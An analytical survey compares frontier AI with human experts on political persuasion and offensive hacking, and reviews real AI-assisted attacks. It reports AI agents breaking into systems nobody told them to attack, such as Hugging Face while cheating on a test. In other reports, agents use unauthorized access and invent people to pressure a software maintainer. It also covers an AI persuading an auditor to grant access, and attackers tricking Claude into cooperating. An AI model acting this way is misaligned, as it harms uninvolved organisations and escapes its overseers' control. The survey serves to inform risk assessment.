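Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with campaign advertisements. In one experiment, talking with a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement, which the researchers estimated from an earlier study. The effects of newer models tested in November 2025 ranged from 11.8 points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the advertisements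 lasted no more than a minute, while a typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words in reply to what the person said. Their usefulness to a campaign would also depend on how many people each could reach.

The strongest comparison is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers matched members of the public, in real time, with either a frontier model or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions), 19 professional canvassers (who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each), and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters chose the issues, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The best persuader in each expert group won £1,000.

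| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, read the AI's instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards, these debaters made about 50% more claims, but the AI still led by 4.1 points. The researchers also compared each persuader except the canvassers with the AI, and found no one who reliably matched it.

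Other kinds of expert might do better. No politicians or experienced salespeople took part, and everyone was persuading strangers by text. The interface also handicapped the human persuaders a little, because they couldn't paste in prepared material or start typing before the other person had replied. On the other hand, the models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are now several releases old.

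### Is it superhuman to win on volume?

The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

A system that persuades better because it writes faster still counts as a better persuader, since persuasion means changing what people believe or do, however many words that takes. People call chess engines superhuman even though the engines examine more positions than a grandmaster can. A campaign using AI would also have no reason to slow it down.

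The AI's advantage depends on the setting. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, and people speak several times faster. In a spoken conversation they could make many more claims, while the AI could make only as many as a listener could follow. A model that is no better than a coached debater when both say the same amount might have no advantage on the telephone, and in person it would lack a face and a reputation.

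The false claims don't disqualify the system either, because deception is a form of persuasion. They would matter if the question were whether AI is better than humans at honest persuasion. In these conversations, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people were barely more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of its claims were false. An honest system could therefore probably persuade people nearly as well, but listeners can't be relied on to be less persuaded by a dishonest one.

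Frontier models are best described as superhuman at changing strangers' opinions in typed conversation, but about as good as a well-prepared champion debater at choosing what to say in 50 words.

### Getting people to act

Giving people more facts helps less when the aim is to get them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects from nuclear weapons to the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their names and email addresses on a separate page. Talking with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

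The models and instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was close to zero (0.05). In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. The most effective, at 23.7 points, let the model choose from all the other techniques, such as helping people plan when they would act or asking for a series of small commitments.

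Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. This matters in politics because a party can win an election by getting more of its own supporters to vote, without changing anyone's mind. An experiment that measures only opinions would miss this kind of influence.

AI also did better than professionals at raising money. In the last of the experiments with human experts, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After the conversation, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports that models have an advantage in written appeals as well.

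These were small actions, however. Giving away 20 pence of an unexpected bonus is very different from setting up a monthly payment, and signing a petition takes far less effort than joining a campaign. The canvassers also had to type their arguments, so much of their experience may have been of little use.

### The argument from scale

Some elections are decided by less than two or three points, and a model can hold millions of conversations at once at little cost. So it seems that whoever controls the most persuasive models could decide close elections or raise large sums of money, even if no single conversation has a dramatic effect.

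The first difficulty is getting people to take part. Most experiments paid participants. The disinformation researcher Ethan Porter predicts in The Spokesman-Review that it will be very hard to get people even to engage with such chatbots outside experiments. A campaign in Wisconsin supports his prediction. Before the state's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group backing the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters to offer a conversation with an AI assistant. Just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

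If each of those conversations made a person 10 percentage points more likely to vote for Taylor, a generous assumption, they would have produced about 1,000 extra votes. That is less than a tenth of a percentage point averaged over everyone who got the text. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of ordinary political advertising at under one point, which is also small, but far more people see advertisements. Taylor won easily, so the texts almost certainly didn't decide the race.

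Other campaigns may get more replies. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms* reports that about 5 to 10% of people respond to texts from the AI texting company Vector Political, and 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. The company had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. That is about one conversation per hundred texts, which is lower than the response rate, perhaps because the company texts some people more than once or doesn't count a brief reply as a conversation. Some people talked to its agent for hours, so the few who reply may be unusually willing to listen, but they may also have already made up their minds. CBS News's *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that a growing number of midterm campaigns were using AI texting by late October. A month after the election, nobody seems to have published a measurement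 of its effect on votes or turnout.

Some people start political conversations with chatbots themselves, without a campaign contacting them. More than a billion people already use chatbots, and Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys in which 10 to 15% of Americans said they used them to learn about elections. Some asked ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. These users have chosen to listen, which removes the main obstacle the Wisconsin campaign faced. Anyone able to change how a popular chatbot answers political questions could reach them without sending any texts.

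A second difficulty is that the effects fade. In September 2026 the researchers who had tested AI against debaters and canvassers surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign could get around this by waiting until the last week, since a vote or donation still counts if the person later has second thoughts. Repeating the conversation might also sustain the effect, but this hasn't been properly tested.

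Rival campaigns can use the same tools. If both sides' chatbots reach the same voter, much of their influence may cancel out, as happens with advertising. That is a good reason to doubt that a party would gain a lasting advantage just by adopting AI. It applies less to the companies that supply the models, which could decide which positions their models will argue for and how well. A campaign might not notice that its opponent was getting better service. Equal access also doesn't guarantee equal quality. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the right-wing chatbots made less accurate claims.

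People's attention is also limited. The conversations with debaters typically lasted 14 minutes, longer than most people would spend discussing tax policy with a stranger. For mass persuasion, how many people hear a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. Governments and large companies can already reach millions of people, but an AI acting alone would first have to gain access to an audience.

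Long relationships with chatbots might change this. A person who has confided in the same assistant for a year may spend hours a week talking to it and trust its advice more than a campaign's. None of the experiments covered such a relationship. Trust could make people easier to influence, but someone who knows an assistant well might also notice when it starts promoting a candidate. This is the biggest gap in the evidence, because so many people already regularly ask chatbots for advice.

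An AI might also gain power by persuading just one person. Some of the scenarios that worry writers on AI risk involve, for example, an engineer who can grant the system access or an auditor who decides whether it is safe. Low response rates and rival campaigns would matter little there, since talking to the system is part of the person's job. But the experiments are a poor guide to whether the AI would succeed, because their participants lost almost nothing by agreeing. An auditor could lose their job, and has colleagues to consult and a reason to be suspicious.

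## Offensive cyber skill in tests against human experts

Offensive cyber skill is the ability to break into computer systems and achieve something there, such as copying data or taking control. It has four main parts: finding a flaw in the target, exploiting it to gain access, moving through the network to whatever the attacker wants, and avoiding detection. People often specialise, so a researcher who finds flaws in web browsers may never have had to hide from a company's security team. Defenders also look for flaws, so skill at finding them can help either side.

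Most tests concentrate on finding and exploiting flaws, because a program can check the result automatically.

| Test | Finding flaws | Exploiting them | Moving through a network | Staying undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, self-contained tasks | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely |
| The Last Ones and Cooling Tower (simulated networks) | Yes, planted ones | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zero Energy (simulated network) | Yes, none planted | Yes | Yes | Barely |
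| Capture-the-flag contests | Yes | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Bug bounties | Yes | Enough to prove the flaw is real | No | No |

### Short tasks and their time horizons

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. Its narrow suite has 96 self-contained tasks in areas such as web security and reverse engineering (working out how a program behaves without its source code). AISI grades the tasks by how much cybersecurity experience a person would need. An apprentice task requires roughly one to three years and an expert task ten or more, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

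AISI also converts its results into time horizons, much as METR does for software. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It mainly reports the horizon at 80% success, and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) so that old and new models get the same allowance. On this measure, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes.

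In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5 months when any single model was left out, and AISI calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's software results.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. If the horizon had grown from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes at the February rate, it would have reached about 40 minutes by April 2026. Instead, Mythos Preview solved the suite's six longest tasks, which take experts between 8 and 12 hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, and did the same with the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best model at hacking at the time, but that explains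 very little of the gap.

The suite had become too easy to measure the models' limits, and these results can't show how far the models exceed it. AISI had only a few human completion times for the six longest tasks. Without the token limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. Some of the successes may also have come from cheating, which AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found in all its cyber capability evaluations.

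### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks. It tests whether a model can carry out a whole operation, in which each step depends on earlier ones. AISI's first well-known range, The Last Ones, represents a small company with about 20 machines. The attacker has to complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the scoring groups the steps into nine milestones, so a model gets credit for partial progress. The second range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

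*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on the two ranges. Each tenfold increase in the computing power a model could use produced a similar amount of extra progress, and the researchers found no point at which this stopped. A low score on a range may therefore mean only that the evaluator's budget was too small to show what the model could do.

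In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It couldn't finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test didn't measure what it could do with the industrial equipment.

AISI then tested a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. Finishing Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had done it before. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

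Several conditions made both ranges easier to attack: the attacker started with access to the network, AISI had planted a route to the goal, nobody was defending the network, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself, but AISI couldn't say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

### Zero Energy

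AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. AISI told the models only that they had to gain administrative control of the research systems. It hadn't planted a route to that goal, so the models had to find out whether it was possible.

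AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives their typical times and costs.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
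| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated technical fault stopped a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. A model that succeeds in twelve out of twelve runs may still sometimes fail, but if its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding in all twelve.

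According to AISI, the models succeeded by treating the network as a research problem. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen models do in its earlier ranges. OpenAI rates a model "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk, if it can either devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal, or independently develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many critical real-world systems. AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

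AISI ran the tests without the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. Those safeguards greatly affect what an ordinary customer can do with the models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that used tricks to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But safeguards restrict the use of a skill that the model already has, so refusal rates are little evidence of what the model could do if it ignored its safeguards, or if someone stole it and removed them.

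A more serious problem is that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively started as attackers with a foothold inside the company. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from within, but weak evidence that they can break into one from outside. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed, so the error probably doesn't explain why the newer models did so much better. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

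No security team was watching the simulated company, which, unlike most real ones, was small and had no cloud services or real users. Zorz notes that AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons, and that the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. But some differences made the task harder. The models had no internet access and no employees to trick, and a small network offers fewer ways in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that AISI regards the results as a minimum estimate of the models' ability, because more computing power, better software or human guidance might improve them.

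No human team has publicly attempted Zero Energy, so it is unclear whether an elite team would need an afternoon or a week to solve it. Some news reports compared the model's five hours with AISI's five months, but, as Thesis9 points out, AISI spent those months building the network that the model broke into.

### Contests with human hackers

Capture-the-flag contests give AI and people the same problems. Teams break into deliberately flawed programs to find hidden strings of text, called flags, and the team with the most points wins. Entrants choose their own tools and usually have a day or more.

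In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research entered AI teams in two open hacking contests. The best AI team finished in the top 5% of around 400 teams in one and the top 10% of around 8,000 in the other. The AI teams beat most entrants, who ranged from beginners to professionals, but trailed the best. In Anthropic's tests that year, Claude did well in student contests and in one with mixed entrants, but solved no challenges at PlaidCTF or in the qualifying round for DEF CON's contest, which both attract some of the world's strongest teams.

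The result was closer in a 2025 contest on industrial systems run by the security company Dragos. This account of it comes from Alias Robotics, which makes CAI, a hacking agent that competed. CAI reached 10,000 points in 5.4 hours, while the five best human teams took roughly 7.4 hours. It was in first place between the seventh and eighth hours. Its operators paused it after 24 hours, when it had solved 32 of the 34 challenges, and it finished sixth. The pause may have lowered its final rank by a place or two. The top three human teams solved 33 challenges, including the hardest of its kind, which no other team completed.

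In 2024 XBOW, another company testing its own agent, ran a more controlled comparison. It gave five professional penetration testers, whom clients pay to break into their systems, 40 hours to attempt 104 web-security problems. The best tester, who had more than 20 years' experience, solved 85%. XBOW's agent also solved 85%, but in 28 minutes. However, XBOW wrote the problems itself, and five testers are too few to represent the best in the world.

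All these results predate Claude Mythos Preview, and AI hacking has improved so much since then that we can't use them to rank today's frontier models. They are better evidence that AI overtakes people first on speed and routine problems, then on most problems, and last on the few that only the top teams can solve.

In August 2025, seven automated systems competed against one another in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Without human intervention, they searched widely used open-source software for flaws that the organisers had planted, and then tried to repair them. Together they found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and fixed 43. They also found 18 genuine flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. The cost was about $152 per task. The result shows that automated flaw-finding was already cheap in 2025, but it doesn't show that the systems were better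 than experts, because no human team searched the same code under the same time limit.

### Finding flaws in real software

Companies that run bug bounties pay outsiders to report flaws in their products. In June 2025 XBOW's AI agent reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, the largest bug-bounty platform, ahead of thousands of human researchers. The researchers chose their own hours and tools, and worked on the products they thought would pay.

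The agent led the leaderboard, which suits machines because it ranks researchers by the total value of their reports. Someone who spends three months on one brilliant discovery can rank below someone who submits hundreds of ordinary ones. Most of the agent's recent reports concerned flaws of medium severity or lower, and XBOW's staff checked the reports before submitting them. The ranking shows that AI could find more flaws than any one person, which is valuable to an attacker who needs only one, but it doesn't show that AI could find the flaws that the best specialists find.

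AI systems have found previously unknown flaws, or zero-days, in software that experts have examined for years. In 2024 Google's Big Sleep agent found one in SQLite, a database program built into most phones. In 2026 Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. GPT-6 Astra has since found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems by itself, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

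When AI finds a flaw that people missed for 27 years, this is limited evidence that it is better than any human expert, because nobody knows how many people had looked at that part of the code, or for how long. Large programs contain more code than experts have time to read closely, so a model that reads all of it will find flaws they never looked for. A list of the model's discoveries also leaves out the flaws that it missed and a person later found. An attacker still benefits from a zero-day even if finding it took patience rather than exceptional skill.

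Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre, said in November 2026 that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on most servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. No team of human specialists has worked at close to that rate, so AI is already superhuman at finding flaws when measured by output.

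GPT-6 Astra isn't superhuman at every security flaw. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, with challenges graded from Easy to Elite. Its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so Irregular's grades evidently don't match how difficult the challenges are for models. Neither model solved any Elite challenges. But Irregular's figures cover GPT-6 Astra and not its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was much faster on Zero Energy, so the Elite challenges may not remain unsolved for long.

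### Why a human completion time isn't a human opponent

AISI's time horizons and its 20-hour estimate for The Last Ones describe how long tasks take a competent expert. A model that completes a 12-hour task has matched the result of an expert who also succeeded, usually in less time.

An elite team has two advantages over a competent expert that such a figure doesn't capture. It may be much quicker, as the maintainers of METR's code were compared with the contractors. Familiarity with a system matters at least as much in hacking, and a task that takes one expert 12 hours might take an hour for another who has spent years on the same kind of software. Team members can also divide the work and check one another's ideas.

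Elite hackers can also do things that an ordinary expert couldn't do in any amount of time. Most professionals might never solve the hardest problem at a top contest, for example, so it would have no completion time for them. A task suite can include such problems only if someone has solved them under timed conditions or an expert guesses how long they would take. A long time horizon is therefore evidence that a model can work through many manageable steps. The Elite challenges and the hardest contest problems are better evidence of how it compares with the best hackers.

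To measure the gap directly, evaluators would have to give several leading teams Zero Energy with the same starting access and a deadline, and let some of them use AI. That would be expensive, because good teams charge a lot and AISI's range takes a model about 15 hours, but it would cost little compared with building the range.

### Hiding from people who are looking

Stealth remains the largest gap in the tests. On Zero Energy, automatic protection ran on the machines, but nobody investigated its alerts. In a real company with a good security team, an alert might lead someone to disconnect a machine, cancel a stolen password or start watching the intruder, and the attacker would have to change plans. The Astra models worked through the network by trial and error for many hours, which might have looked very suspicious to a person watching, but no one has published a test of this.

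There is a little evidence on parts of the skill. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of Irregular's 22 short challenges at least once. Evasion is one of the three areas they cover, so the model can probably get past some automatic defences. But solving a task once in several tries isn't much use to an intruder, because the first failure may alert the defenders.

Professional attackers who specialise in stealth may spend weeks inside a network doing very little. Models would need similar restraint, which the ranges have not so far required. But many companies do not monitor their networks overnight, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run was short enough to fit into a single night. AISI said in the spring that it was adding active defences to its ranges. Until it publishes results from them, nobody can say whether frontier models are better or worse at hiding than a good human team.

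### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't monitor what people do with it or withdraw it later. Users can also remove its safeguards. The delay before open models match closed ones is roughly the time defenders have to prepare.

AISI estimated in mid-2026 that open models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the best open model it tested. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on the narrow tasks, and Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, on The Last Ones. Both Claude models predate Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that open models might take longer to match the jump in skill that came with it.

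In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had become the first model to do so about three months earlier. On 41 harder tasks, leading American models produced full exploits for 20 and Kimi K3 for none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The delay before open-weight models catch up is therefore short for attacks on weakly defended networks and longer for exploiting flaws in well-protected software.

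Open models are also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. Repeating an attack helps only if the model sometimes succeeds, though, and V4-Pro did not get as far through the network as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

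## What AI hacking has done outside tests

AI hacking outside tests has taken three forms. In some attacks, people use AI as a tool and direct the work themselves. In others, people pick the targets and leave most of the attack to AI agents. In 2026, several agents also broke into systems that nobody had told them to attack. Spies and criminals have done most of the known damage. The agents' own break-ins have done much less, but they are closer to what writers on AI risk worry about, because no person chose the target.

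### People attacking with AI help

The best-documented case is a Russian espionage operation described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly Ukrainian and European ministries, defence bodies and drone makers. They used Claude at every stage, including running commands inside victims' networks and rebuilding their malware whenever a security product detected it. A person still chose each target, but some routine theft ran on a schedule with nobody involved.

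The hackers took email from at least eight organisations. They also stole more than 300,000 national identity records, and registry data on more than half a million companies, from a North African government authority. Microsoft separately described part of the campaign in July 2026, so the evidence doesn't come from Anthropic alone. It is hard to say how much AI added to the damage, because Russian state hackers could already carry out large thefts without it.

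Criminals have also used AI to find new flaws. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first zero-day attack tool that Google believed a criminal group had developed with AI. The criminals planned to use it on many victims at once, but Google warned the maker of the vulnerable software and may have stopped them. Google inferred from the code that AI was involved, because it contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Attackers still use AI mostly for research and troubleshooting, as other people do.

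### People directing autonomous attacks

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators chose the targets and got Claude to cooperate by pretending to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

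Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions and gave no figure for how much data the group took. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, which made the operation less efficient because the operators had to check its results.

Within a year, criminals and a lone activist were working in much the same way. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it, took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment-card records. In another attack, they had agents do nearly all the work of collecting login tokens for more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used agents to search security products for flaws around the clock. One of its automated workflows found more than a dozen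 possible zero-days in a month.

The French-speaking activist attacked 42 organisations, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and got into at least 14. The stolen data included about 140,000 records that revealed people's political opinions. The activist used Claude for a month with access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers.

The activist got into a third of the targets, while the Chinese state group got into only a handful of its 30. The difference is little evidence that Claude had improved, because a political party is usually easier to break into than a large technology company. The bigger change is in who can attack, since Anthropic says campaigns like the activist's would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

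However, how autonomously the AI worked is a poor guide to how much damage an attack did. Several of the most serious breaches in Anthropic's report came from operations where a person directed every step. Even in the most automated operations, people chose the targets and decided how to make money from what they stole. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, and it can't see attacks that use other companies' models or open-weight models running on the attacker's own machines.

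### Agents that nobody told to attack

The most serious of these incidents began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had meant to keep the models off the internet. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running mostly on an unreleased research model got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were largely trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. The agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

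This is strong evidence of capability, because the agents found and combined previously unknown flaws in software that a real company was using. But they had advantages that most attackers lack. Many agents shared their discoveries, and those that drove the attack used enormous amounts of computing power. The agents also weren't especially good at hiding. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, within a week of its start, but didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

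An earlier break-in, in Australia, required less skill. On 18 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get unpublished data from one government body, then broke into a Medicare statistics website run by another, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It retrieved non-public statistics, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or deleted anything. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles as saying the information was "not sitting behind a particularly high fence".

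AISI had its own incident in late July, while running a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused after a warning from a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026).

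AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so they hadn't escaped from anything. AISI found no real-world harm, so the incident is better evidence of what agents will try than of what they can achieve. The agents also tried to trick people, which the cyber ranges don't test, but two alert people stopped them.

Anthropic has disclosed that Claude hacked three organisations during an evaluation, according to Mobile Europe's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents attempt cyber attacks in UK test* (2026). In most of these incidents, the agents ran without the safeguards that apply to ordinary users. OpenAI later found that its standard software and instructions for ChatGPT could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. The incidents are therefore better evidence of the models' skill than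 of how often a customer's agent would do this.

### A trial with less skilled attackers

Threat reports can't show what attackers would have achieved without AI. AISI commissioned a randomised trial from RAND, an American research organisation, to measure that. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, in which about half of 157 participants had access to AI and the rest did not. The participants ranged from novices to people with technical skills, but none were expert hackers. They attempted three complete attacks, made up of linked challenges, between September 2025 and January 2026. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

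AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed an attack, and nearly everyone failed the harder ones with or without it. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but the differences in speed weren't statistically significant.

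A trial of this size could easily miss a useful effect. If half of the participants were novices and about half of those novices finished the easiest attack, the gap between novices with and without AI would have to be about 22 percentage points to be statistically significant, so an 18-point gap could be due to chance.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. The researchers think it gave novices basic skills or the motivation to continue, more than an advantage at every step. Refusals slowed people down. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of that group needed at least three follow-up messages.

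Aguirre and colleagues recommend measuring AI's effect on bottlenecks, the steps where a little help would lead to many more successful attacks. They also want standard tests of uplift, so that researchers can compare studies, and a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to real attacks. The trial is already dated because all its models came out before Claude Mythos Preview, and because participants had to carry out the attacks themselves, while an agent can now do much of that work.

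### AI on the defenders' side

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week project in which AISI used frontier models to search for weaknesses in a test copy of its own research platform. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150, and the models cost less than £1,000 for the whole project. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the route.

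The main burden was on people's time. Asking a model to read the source code was the easiest method to set up and produced the most warnings of serious flaws, but many of these proved harmless or impossible to exploit, and only experienced engineers could tell which ones mattered. Attackers have less need to sort through false alarms, because they can usually find out whether a supposed flaw works by trying it.

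The exercise was also a small test of the agents' stealth. AISI's basic commercial alarm system detected none of their activity, while a more advanced one detected some of it. A company with only basic alarms might not notice such an intruder.

Defenders have also used AI during real attacks. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from a break-in to its systems within hours instead of days, according to Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm*. Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in operating systems, browsers and open-source software in 2026, according to Anthropic. But finding a flaw protects users only once someone fixes it and they install the update, and attackers can study the update to learn how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

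### Has harm grown as fast as test scores?

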